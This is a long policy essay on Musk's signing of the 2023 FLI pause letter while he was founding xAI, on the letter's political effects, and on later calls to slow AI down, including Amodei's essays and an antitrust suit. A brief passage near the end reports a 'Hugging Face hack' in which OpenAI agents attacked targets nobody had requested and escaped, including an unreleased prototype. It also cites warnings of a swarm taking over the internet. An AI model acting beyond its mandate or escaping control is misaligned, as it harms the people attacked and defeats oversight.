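Musk incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. The state filing listed him as director and Jared Birchall, who manages his personal wealth, as secretary. The Wall Street Journal obtained the filing in April, and Silicon Republic covered it alongside two other reports suggesting that Musk had done more than register a company. Business Insider had reported that he had recently bought about 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, for one of Twitter's data centres. Its source said Twitter had very little other reason to spend so much on them. The Financial Times had reported that he was assembling a team of researchers and asking SpaceX and Tesla investors for money.

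| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March 2023 | Musk incorporates X.AI |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date on the letter |
| 28–29 March | The letter becomes public, with Musk among the signatories |
| April | Newspapers report the chips, the hiring and the filing; Musk says he will launch an AI called TruthGPT |
| 16 June | Musk says he had not expected anyone to agree to the pause |
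| 12 July | Musk announces xAI |
| 22 September | The six months end, counting from the date on the letter |
| Early November | xAI releases its first model, Grok, to a small group |
| February 2025 | xAI releases Grok-3 |

*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a live account of the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, wrongly says that Musk signed the letter shortly before he incorporated xAI. The letter used GPT-4 as its threshold, and OpenAI released GPT-4 five days after Musk registered his company, so he could hardly have signed first. The mistake makes Musk look better, as if he had asked for a pause, seen that nobody would agree, and only then decided to compete.

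Musk could have registered the company without firm plans, since doing so costs little. The chips and the hiring are better evidence that he meant to compete, but newspapers reported them in April, so it is unclear how far along he was when he signed. OpenAI (2025) alleged in a court filing that he spent March to July recruiting researchers with the promise of a rival to OpenAI.

### Musk's explanations

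Musk told the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to say "for the record" that there should be one. He also made the precautionary argument there, saying that AI would most likely turn out well but that people should minimise the chance of something going wrong because a good outcome was not certain (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*).

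By June it was clear that no laboratory would stop, so Musk's remark is weaker evidence of his expectations in March than Marcus's essay is of Marcus's. The remark is still plausible. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had guessed in March that the people behind the letter "intended it, probably, as a conversation starter". If the head of a company that would have had to pause could see this, Musk probably could too.

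Musk gave a fuller account on 12 July, the day he announced xAI, in a live audio discussion on Twitter with two members of Congress. He said he would pause really advanced AI if he could, but "it doesn't seem like that is realistic", so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way", according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China* (2023). He meant an AI that was as curious and truth-seeking as possible, which he thought would look after people because humanity is "much more interesting than not humanity".

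This is a hope about how a curious machine would behave, and it isn't very reassuring. Biologists find mice interesting and still experiment on them. The letter had instead called for safety protocols that developers would share and outside experts would audit.

Musk's advice to Congress that evening was also very different from the letter, which had asked governments to impose a moratorium at once if companies did not pause quickly. He suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning about AI before overseeing it in consultation with the industry. He also liked the idea of a self-regulatory body similar to the Motion Picture Association, which rates films. But in the same discussion he predicted that superintelligence would arrive in five or six years. If it took five and lawmakers spent three of them learning, they would have two years left to write rules and start enforcing them.

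Two days later, in mid-July, Musk held another discussion to present xAI. He explained his decision to join the race by saying that AGI seemed to be coming anyway, so one could "either be a spectator or a participant", and a spectator couldn't do much to influence the outcome. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) reported that he also said he did not want one company to dominate AI and that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI.

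The remaining explanations come from Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he claimed that the company had abandoned the non-profit mission he had helped to fund. He gave a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) in September 2025, and the transcript became public early in 2026. Musk said he had signed the letter because "it seemed like a good idea", and denied that he had done so because he had just incorporated a competitor. According to The Indian Express' *'Grok hasn't driven anyone to suicide, ChatGPT has'* (2026), he had wanted "to urge caution with AI development" and for AI safety "to be prioritised". This is milder than his explanation in Paris, where he remembered wanting to say that there should be a pause.

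At the trial in spring 2026, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk why he hadn't disclosed his new company when he signed. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed.

Musk's founding of xAI is relevant to his signature because an open letter works only by persuading people, and famous names are a large part of what persuades them. FLI listed him as the chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. Readers who saw his name in March would have wanted to know that he also had a new AI company, even if they then decided that it didn't matter.

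Musk was under oath in 2025 and 2026, but he also had a case to win. OpenAI wanted jurors to see him as a jealous competitor, so it suited him to say that he had signed out of concern for safety. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that he argued the only way to stop AI "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. But he also made an admission that did not help him, telling Savitt that running an AI company for profit created "some safety risk". When Savitt asked whether xAI suffered from that risk, Musk answered "Yes", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

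Musk's explanations don't contradict one another. Someone can think a pause is a good idea, expect nobody to agree to it, sign the letter anyway and then build a company. Only in his July 2023 account does he try to connect the pause with xAI, and he leaves out that the company came before the letter.

### Would the pause have stopped xAI?

xAI certainly trained models during the six months that the letter covered. In its November announcement of Grok, xAI wrote that after its launch in July it had trained a prototype called Grok-0, which had 33 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The prototype came close to the abilities of LLaMA 2, a model from Meta with about twice as many. xAI then made large improvements to produce Grok-1, the model behind the first Grok chatbot, and said that it had developed Grok-1 over four months. The Prompt Engineering Guide, a website for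 people who build with AI models, gives October 2023 as the cutoff date for Grok-1's initial training, so the work apparently began within the letter's six months and ran past the end of them.

Grok-1 was not more powerful than GPT-4. It scored 73% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, and 63.2% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. In xAI's own comparisons, it beat GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model, and Inflection-1, from the company Reid Hoffman co-founded. It trailed GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Unveils Grok, Here's Everything You Need To Know* (2023). On a Hungarian school mathematics exam, Grok-1 scored 59% and GPT-4 scored 68%.

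The day before xAI released its model, Fortune quoted Musk as saying that in some important respects it was "the best that currently exists". xAI's test results don't support the claim, so he may have been thinking of the model's access to live posts on X, formerly Twitter.

So xAI kept to the letter's limit for the six months, but only because it had no model powerful enough to exceed it. This matters for judging Musk's signature, since the request would have been a sacrifice for a company ready to train GPT-4's successor, but xAI was still trying to match GPT-3.5 and did not have to cancel or delay anything.

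Once xAI was able to pass the limit, it went far past it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It estimates 3.0 × 10²⁵ for Grok-2, about one and a half times as many as GPT-4, and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3, about 23 times as many as GPT-4. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was also the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released the same month, took about a seventh as many operations as Grok-3, though it labels that estimate as low-precision.

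OpenAI's 2025 court filing gives some support to the estimate for GPT-4. In it, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 had taken 67 times as much computing power to train as GPT-3. OpenAI had earlier published a figure of about 3.1 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3, which would put GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵. The lawyers may have taken the ratio from a public database such as Epoch's, so the filing is not necessarily an independent check.

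Training Grok-3 did not break the letter's literal terms, because the six months had ended long before. Other companies also trained larger models than GPT-4. But FLI had wanted its policies in place before anyone trained such models, and less than two years after signing, Musk was responsible for the largest training run Epoch had recorded.

### Why he might have signed

OpenAI has made the most detailed case that the signature was a tactic. In its April 2025 counterclaims against Musk, it wrote that he "quietly created" xAI and then, days later, "noisily supported" a moratorium. OpenAI said the moratorium's effect would have been "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up". OpenAI made these allegations in litigation against a rival. It also quoted the letter loosely, writing that Musk had warned of "profound risks to society and humanity", when the phrase is FLI's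 and FLI had written only that AI "can pose" such risks.

OpenAI is mostly right about the effect. A limit set at the level of the best existing model restricts only the companies that have reached it. If xAI had been 18 months behind OpenAI, and OpenAI had stopped for six months while xAI carried on, the gap would have shrunk to 12 months. Every other company behind OpenAI would have gained in the same way.

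Musk could have stood to benefit from the pause without having supported it for that reason. FLI's staff wrote the letter, and Tegmark said that Musk had no part in drafting it, so there is no evidence that he chose the threshold that suited him. A plan to stall OpenAI would also have depended on OpenAI complying with a non-binding letter, which Musk says he never expected. And if OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time, a pause would have done very little to stall it even if everyone had agreed, though Musk may not have known this in March.

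A less ambitious tactic would fit the facts better, because the letter could have damaged OpenAI's reputation or led regulators to act against it even if no one paused. OpenAI alleges that a few weeks after the letter, Musk's personal lawyer demanded confidential documents from it, presenting him as a worried former donor and never mentioning that he was building a competitor. When OpenAI tried to restrict how Musk could use the documents, it says, the lawyer replied that OpenAI would "regret this conversation". If this account, which comes only from OpenAI, is accurate, Musk hid a competitor's interest behind public-spirited concern at least once that spring, which makes it easier to believe that he did the same when he signed the letter.

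OpenAI also exaggerates how long xAI stayed secret. Musk did not announce the company until 12 July, as OpenAI complains, but he had said in April that he would launch TruthGPT to rival Google's and Microsoft's chatbots (Sriram, Mehta and colleagues, 2023), and newspapers had already published the Nevada filing. According to OpenAI's own chronology, Musk received the documents about two weeks before he criticised OpenAI on television in mid-May. By then, anyone at OpenAI who read the business news could have known what he was doing. He did, however, keep quiet about xAI in late March, when people were deciding what to make of his signature.

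Musk said in July 2023 that he had wanted a pause, saw that it was unrealistic and resigned himself to competing. If he meant that he gave up after the letter failed, his explanation doesn't fit the dates, because he had incorporated X.AI before there was a letter to sign. He could also have meant that he had given up on a pause by early March and signed anyway, which fits the dates and would not make him a hypocrite.

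As the two-company payoff table showed, a sincere supporter of a joint pause can still prepare to race in case there isn't one, just as a government can propose an arms treaty while it builds weapons. But a government that wanted the treaty would normally admit to having the weapons and offer to give them up if its rivals did the same. Musk did not offer in any of his explanations to hold xAI to the limit if the other companies agreed to it. That promise would have been easy to make in 2023, when xAI was far below the limit.

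He may simply have wanted to put his opinion on record, as he said in Paris. This explanation has the most support. It doesn't require him to have expected a pause, it fits his remark about a non-binding letter, and it resembles what Marcus and several of the less famous signatories said about themselves. He had already shown concern about AI in 2015, when he gave $10 million to FLI and helped to found OpenAI, which he told jurors was a non-profit because he was worried about AI safety. He testified that he also warned President Obama about AI that year, though Axios reports that Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about that. The donation and the founding of OpenAI came eight years before he founded xAI, so he is very unlikely to have invented a fear of AI to help that company.

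Musk's history with OpenAI also shows that his fear of AI was closely tied to a wish to control it. In 2017, when OpenAI's founders were discussing a for-profit arm, Musk wanted to be its chief executive, own most of its shares and, in his words, "unequivocally have initial control". That September he had Birchall, later the secretary of X.AI, register a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, according to OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, objected that the plan could lead to an "AGI dictatorship". The other founders refused Musk's terms, so he proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla. They refused that too, and he left. OpenAI quoted Musk's own emails, but it chose which ones, and others may reflect better on him.

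In both 2017 and 2023, Musk responded to the danger of AI by trying to build it in a company he ran. At the trial, Savitt suggested that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in charge. Savitt meant this as an accusation, but it may also fairly describe a sincere belief. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous in the wrong hands, and trusts himself with it, can start a rival to OpenAI in the same month that he calls for OpenAI to stop, without feeling any contradiction. This would explain all the dates without a secret plan or a late change of mind. It would also mean that he wanted something rather different from the letter's proposal that everybody stop.

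Musk's signature can't show whether he was sincere, because a schemer would have signed the letter, and so would a worried man whose company was years from the letter's limit. An action that cost him money, such as delaying a model that was ready to train, would be stronger evidence.

The trial also did not settle why Musk signed the letter, because nobody had asked the jury to decide that. On 18 May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. Savitt said afterwards that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, while Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality".

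### Other people with money at stake

Musk's donations to FLI gave critics a second reason for suspicion. He gave the $10 million eight years before xAI existed, so he cannot have meant it to help the company. But his foundation was still a major donor when the letter came out, and FLI would probably have found it awkward to ask him whether he was planning to compete with the companies he was asking to pause.

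Musk was not the only signatory with an interest in an AI company. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, which mainly made image generators, so a limit on systems more powerful than GPT-4 posed little threat to it. In April 2023, a few weeks after the letter, the company released its first language models, which were far smaller than GPT-4. Like Musk, Mostaque asked for a pause that would have restricted OpenAI and left his own company free to grow. But the letter listed his job next to his name, so readers could take his interest into account.

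Jaan Tallinn's financial interest in a pause is harder to work out. He was an early investor in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led a large funding round for Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. A long pause would have hurt his investment in Anthropic, which was close enough to the leading companies for a pause to interfere with its plans. But Anthropic was also behind OpenAI, so a short pause might have helped it catch up. There is no sign that Tallinn signed for the money, and he had co-founded FLI years before he invested in Anthropic.

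The DeepMind and Microsoft employees who signed had the clearest reason not to, because they were asking their own employers to stop. They could expect to annoy people at work and perhaps to see their shares lose value. Their signatures are better evidence of real concern than Musk's or Mostaque's, although hardly anyone mentions them.

Many of the letter's opponents had commercial interests too. Mollman reported that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a $2 billion company that builds language models, called the pause "not plausibly implementable" and debating human extinction "an absurd use of our time". Bill Gates, who also criticised the proposal, co-founded Microsoft, and Hoffman co-founded Inflection. Disqualifying everyone with an interest in an AI company would have removed much of the expertise from both sides of the debate. Marcus's advice to judge the letter by its content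 is sensible, provided that people who are asked to trust a name know about that person's interests.

### What Musk's conduct is evidence of

The timeline reflects badly on Musk. When he signed the letter, he was preparing to enter the business it would have restricted and had not told the public. When a lawyer asked him about this three years later, he played down the letter instead of explaining himself. This doesn't mean he was lying about his fears, but his signature deserves much less weight than one from someone with nothing to gain.

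xAI's later record also makes it harder to accept that Musk "just wanted" safety to come first. In January 2026, nude images that Grok had generated of people without their consent flooded X, and some reportedly showed minors. The Indian Express reported that the European Union and California's attorney general opened investigations. At the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers that despite his talk of risk, he was building a company "in the exact same space". Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that she then told both sides not to discuss the dangers of AI to humanity because the case was about something else.

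The letter's argument does not depend on Musk. FLI's claims about uncontrollable systems and companies racing each other were true or false regardless of who agreed with them. Without Musk's signature, FLI would have had the same evidence but a smaller audience. It is a mistake to accept the precautionary argument because he signed the letter or to reject it because he founded xAI.

Musk's conduct fits the coordination argument rather well, but it is only weak evidence for it. He said he would press pause if he could, then chose to take part in AI development, and so sounded like someone caught in a race. But we don't know how much he wanted the pause, and someone who did not want one at all would have behaved the same way. He is also a poor example of how hard it is to pause alone, because he never tried it and had no model to pause in March 2023.

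Musk could also have stayed out, a choice OpenAI and Google no longer had. By joining, he made it harder to arrange the joint pause he said he wanted. If each leading company had an independent 90% chance of agreeing to a pause, the chance that all of them would agree would be 59% with five companies and 53% with six. Somebody would also have to inspect the sixth company's data centres. In 2023, other companies could have paused without xAI and lost little by leaving it out, but by February 2025 such a pause would have excluded the company with the largest known training run.

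## Do the letter's effects and its supporters' later demands fit the purpose they gave?

The letter got a lot of attention but did not bring about a pause, and it is hard to show that it caused any particular law. FLI's later demands rest on the same arguments as the letter, about racing and about systems that nobody can reliably control. But FLI went from asking developers to stop work on the next generation of models in 2023 to asking them to stop work on superintelligence in 2025. Apart from Musk, the best-known people who called for a slowdown in 2026 had not signed the letter, and they asked for something milder.

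### What followed the letter

The letter had no visible effect on AI training. A year later, Aguirre wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had better news about politics. In its six-month statement, it cited hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law and polls that showed public concern. Tegmark told Albergotti the same week that politicians suddenly felt comfortable asking questions about AI. By March 2024, Aguirre could also cite an executive order from President Biden, the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the EU AI Act. That month, FLI told newsletter subscribers in *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024) that "far more than we could have predicted" had happened since the letter.

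Most of these events had other likely causes. ChatGPT had made AI an everyday topic months before the letter. On 1 May 2023, Hinton announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement called for no restrictions, and the heads of all the major AI companies backed it, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a comparison of such appeals. Ministers probably had more reason to act on a warning from the people building the systems than on a letter most of those people had declined to sign.

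Events in the five weeks between the letter and Hinton's announcement can help separate these causes. On 17 April, Reuters reported that 12 members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act had published their own open letter. They disagreed with some of FLI's more alarmist statements, but accepted its main point that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised rules designed for the most capable general models and asked for a world summit. This is the clearest sign that FLI's letter influenced lawmakers, because they said they were responding to it. But the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so FLI's letter can have affected only the Act's contents.

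After 1 May the causes are much harder to separate. Altman and Marcus testified at a Senate hearing on 16 May, where the witnesses discussed the proposed pause. So the letter helped to set the agenda, though senators had good reason to question the head of OpenAI that spring even without it. Britain announced its summit in early June, about a week after the extinction statement.

| Event | Date | Evidence of a link to the letter | Position in late 2026 |
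|---|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing | 16 May 2023 | Marcus testified, and the witnesses discussed the pause | Congress had passed no general law on AI safety |
| US executive order | 30 October 2023 | Timing only | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| Bletchley summit | 1–2 November 2023 | The European lawmakers had asked for a summit, but Britain organised this one | The declaration that 28 countries signed was never binding |
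| EU AI Act | Passed by the European Parliament on 13 March 2024 | The same lawmakers cited the letter while drafting it | In force, with some duties postponed |

The executive order and the AI Act both defined what counts as a powerful model, which FLI had left open. Biden's order made developers report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The AI Act presumes that a model poses special risks if its training took more than 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. FLI had suggested measuring models by training computation, but many researchers favoured that measure, so its adoption is weak evidence of FLI's influence.

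The American rule had little time to have an effect. Trump revoked the order the month before the release of Musk's Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ operations. The European rule has lasted longer. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which are closest to what FLI asked for in the letter, began to apply in August 2025. The EU did postpone the Act's duties for high-risk uses in July 2026, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

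By the summer of 2026, the US government had also shown that it could hold back a model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. In 2023, Aguirre had complained that governments had no brakes. These restrictions were a partial brake, since they limited access and release rather than training. Officials were also responding to what the new models could do rather than to the letter.

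### Public opinion

Tegmark told Albergotti that opinion polls had "really changed after the letter" and cited one in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, but a poll taken only after the letter can't show that opinion changed.

The Pew Research Center asked a more general question before and after the letter. *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reported that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 38% in December 2022. The figure had been 37% in 2021, so opinion had moved very little before the 14-point rise. About 11,000 people answered each of the two later surveys, so the rise was not a sampling accident. But in the more than seven months between those surveys, millions of people also tried a chatbot for the first time, Hinton left Google, and the extinction statement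 came out.

*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), a Rethink Priorities survey conducted in mid-April, estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it. Hinton could not have caused this, because he had not yet spoken. The letter may not have caused it either, since people often agree with a cautious-sounding proposal when they first hear it. The survey suggests that FLI was asking for something fairly popular. Finding out whether the letter changed minds would have required asking the same question in the weeks before and after it appeared.

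### Was starting a conversation a fair test?

Within weeks of signing, Bengio and Marcus both cited public discussion as a reason they had signed, so Tegmark did not invent that aim in September when he said he had never expected an immediate pause. Critics can object that FLI began to judge the letter by the debate it started only once the pause had failed, but this is an unfair account of what the supporters wanted.

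A better complaint is that starting a conversation was too easy a test, because any letter Musk signed about such a widely discussed technology was going to do that. For a meaningful test, FLI would have needed to name a result that the letter could plausibly have failed to achieve.

Tegmark said he wanted people to feel safe discussing a slowdown. If fear of ridicule had kept them quiet and the letter reduced that fear, they should have begun to speak up. Company heads who had refused to pause did sign the extinction statement two months later. But Altman and Hassabis had already voiced their fears in interviews that FLI cited in the letter's footnotes. Hinton had held back for a different reason, as he did not want to criticise Google while he worked there. This evidence only slightly supports Tegmark's claim.

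Starting a debate that leads to rules is harder, and FLI had said in March 2023 that it wanted to channel political will. Six months after the letter, Marcus was already complaining about inaction. In July 2026, Tegmark was still arguing, on Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, that American AI companies faced less regulation than sandwich shops. So if the letter was meant to bring about oversight in the United States, Tegmark himself does not think it has succeeded.

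Semafor expressed similar doubts in 2025, when scientists and politicians called for international "red lines" on AI. It wrote that such efforts increasingly felt like "experts screaming into the void", though it accepted that some governments, such as the EU, had acted. The 2023 letter did get an answer, from at least 12 lawmakers, but opponents could also mock it for a prediction that FLI had not made.

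### What FLI asked for next

If FLI's real concerns were racing and oversight, FLI should have kept raising them after the six months ended. The table compares the letter with FLI's later demands and with two calls by other people in 2026.

| Demand | What it would restrict | Threshold | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter, March 2023 | Training | More powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
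| FLI's proposals, September 2023 | Deployment, with tracking of computing power | "Powerful" systems | Until a developer proves that its system is safe |
| FLI's superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development | AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet, but it asks for tools to slow automated AI development | None | Not stated |
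| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | The speed at which models improve | The most advanced models | Perhaps "an extra year or two" |

FLI's September 2023 proposals fit the letter well. FLI wanted to register large concentrations of computing power, audit powerful systems, and license their deployment only if developers could prove that they were safe, secure and ethical. The letter already included audits and the tracking of computing power, and FLI had already written that developers should proceed only once they were confident of a system's effects.

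Licensing deployment is different from halting training, but Tegmark was still interested in controlling training. When Albergotti asked whether it would be too late to test a dangerous system once somebody had built it, Tegmark replied that governments also regulate laboratories that study dangerous viruses, long before anybody has a product to sell. He also wanted chip makers to check who their big customers were, because data centres are large enough to see from space.

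The bigger change came on 22 October 2025, when FLI published a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agreed that developers would build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported the project. FLI's press release announcing the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is now dated March 2026 on its website, but RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirm the October date.

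Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Harari signed both the letter and the statement. Hinton, who had not signed in 2023, joined them, along with Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, which FLI released soon after, reports about twice as many signatures as the letter received. But according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, no leader of an AI company had signed the statement by the end of that month. That included Musk, who had signed the letter but was now running an AI company.

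The prohibition could last far longer than six months, but it would also begin much later. Nobody had built superintelligence by 2025. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that he and some colleagues had recently estimated that GPT-4 was 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 was 57%. Superintelligence lies beyond AGI, so a company could have trained GPT-5 without breaking the prohibition, even though FLI had named GPT-5 in an early draft of the letter.

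FLI also changed how it described its aim. In September 2023, Tegmark wanted safety standards that would "slow down the riskiest developments". In the 2025 press release, FLI said that leading figures were calling for controllable AI tools "rather than slowing down AI development". Aguirre had moved in this direction by March 2024, when he recommended investing in narrow systems that solve particular problems.

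The statement had a different target from the letter, but its reasoning was similar. Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. This is a strange description of a text that calls for a prohibition. He presumably meant that developers could end the prohibition by showing that their technology was safe, and the letter's condition worked the same way. The statement's demand for public consent is also in the letter, where FLI wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

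FLI had already asked in 2023 about minds that might replace us, and it did not change its demand to excuse a failed prediction, since it had not predicted a disaster from the next model. But it had also written that the moment to stop was "now", and laboratories have since trained many larger models. Either those models were safe enough to train, in which case the 2023 threshold was too low, or they weren't, and FLI should explain why its main demand no longer covers them. Its press release doesn't explain this. FLI may have chosen a demand that more people would support. It doesn't seem to have decided that the letter was wrong, since it complained in June 2026 that nobody had heeded it.

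FLI also continued to make big claims about public opinion. Its 2025 poll found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, 73% wanted strong regulation, and 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently subtracted the 5% from 100%, which counts everyone who was unsure or wanted only mild regulation as an opponent of the race. The 64% is a better guide to public opinion, and it is still a clear majority.

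### The 2026 calls to slow down

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 made almost the same coordination argument as the 2023 letter, and wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as a growing consensus among the people building AI.

However, they asked for much less than FLI had. They only wanted government help in developing tools for a slowdown, and Zvi stressed that they were not asking anyone to change pace yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also noted that they did not call for a pause. Tegmark was pleased anyway. On Democracy Now! he summed up their message as "Maybe we should at least build some brakes", which is close to what Aguirre had said when the six months ended.

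Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in the Hugging Face hack, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, a much more specific warning than any in the 2023 letter.

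His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

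FLI had asked for something similar to the first two in the letter, where it wanted shared safety protocols that independent experts would audit.

Amodei nevertheless thinks the idea of pausing "made little sense back then". He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth studying, and that trying to make them safe would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He writes that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong. If he is right, a pause in 2023 would have delayed the danger without reducing it much, which seriously weakens the precautionary argument.

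But FLI wanted time for regulators, auditing and liability law as well as research, and governments could have begun work on all three without a more capable model to study. An earlier start would have helped with a problem Amodei himself raised in the same essay. He complained that passing laws can take time while AI advances very quickly, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

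Amodei also says that pacing does not mean halting training, so in that sense he wants less than FLI did. But he hopes to gain a year or two before models become critically dangerous, which is more than a six-month halt could have provided. If models would otherwise reach that point in two years, developers would have to cut their average speed by a third to gain one year and by half to gain two.

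*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. It proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. Amodei had therefore come to accept much of FLI's diagnosis and several of its policies, but still rejected the pause it had called for.

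Altman changed his mind more. In 2023 he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. In July 2026 he said AI development might have to slow down so that society could adapt, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site. He said the difficulty was finding a way to slow down that didn't shut out competitors or look like collusion.

Musk replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's September essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that this supports the argument without committing him to any policy. He later added that research was unlikely to slow down but companies could choose not to release new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

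That is nearly the reverse of the letter he signed, which would have stopped training and left existing products on the market. Holding back a release can prevent customers from misusing a model, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face hack, because the models that escaped included an unreleased prototype that OpenAI was testing internally. Musk is still concerned about AI, but in 2026, when a pause in training would have meant a large sacrifice for his own company, he proposed holding back releases instead.

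FLI was lukewarm about that autumn's calls for pacing. On 24 September, it welcomed similar calls from world leaders at the United Nations but said the situation required "practical solutions".

### The antitrust lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI. They claim the companies broke US antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their central argument, that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

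The evidence of an agreement looks rather weak. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. They rely mainly on those from 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. They also cite the employees' letter, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Endorsing an essay is not obviously a promise to follow it, and a three-word post commits its writer to very little. But Altman also announced that OpenAI would adopt the embedded evaluators and said it did not need "to wait for an antitrust exemption" to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Amodei had been more cautious and asked the government for a narrow waiver.

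If the plaintiffs' theory is right, the pause that FLI requested in 2023 might also have been illegal, because it asked competing companies to stop together. The letter does not mention antitrust law. In the two-company payoff table, a joint pause was worth 3 to each company and a race was worth 2. If the companies expect lawsuits over a joint pause to reduce each one's payoff by more than 1, they will prefer the race, even if each trusts the other to keep its word.

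The plaintiffs object to only part of what the letter asked for. They accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety reasons. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also have no complaint about companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A government-imposed moratorium, FLI's fallback in 2023, would therefore avoid their objection. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies controlled its safety through private agreements, which is close to FLI's complaint about unelected tech leaders.

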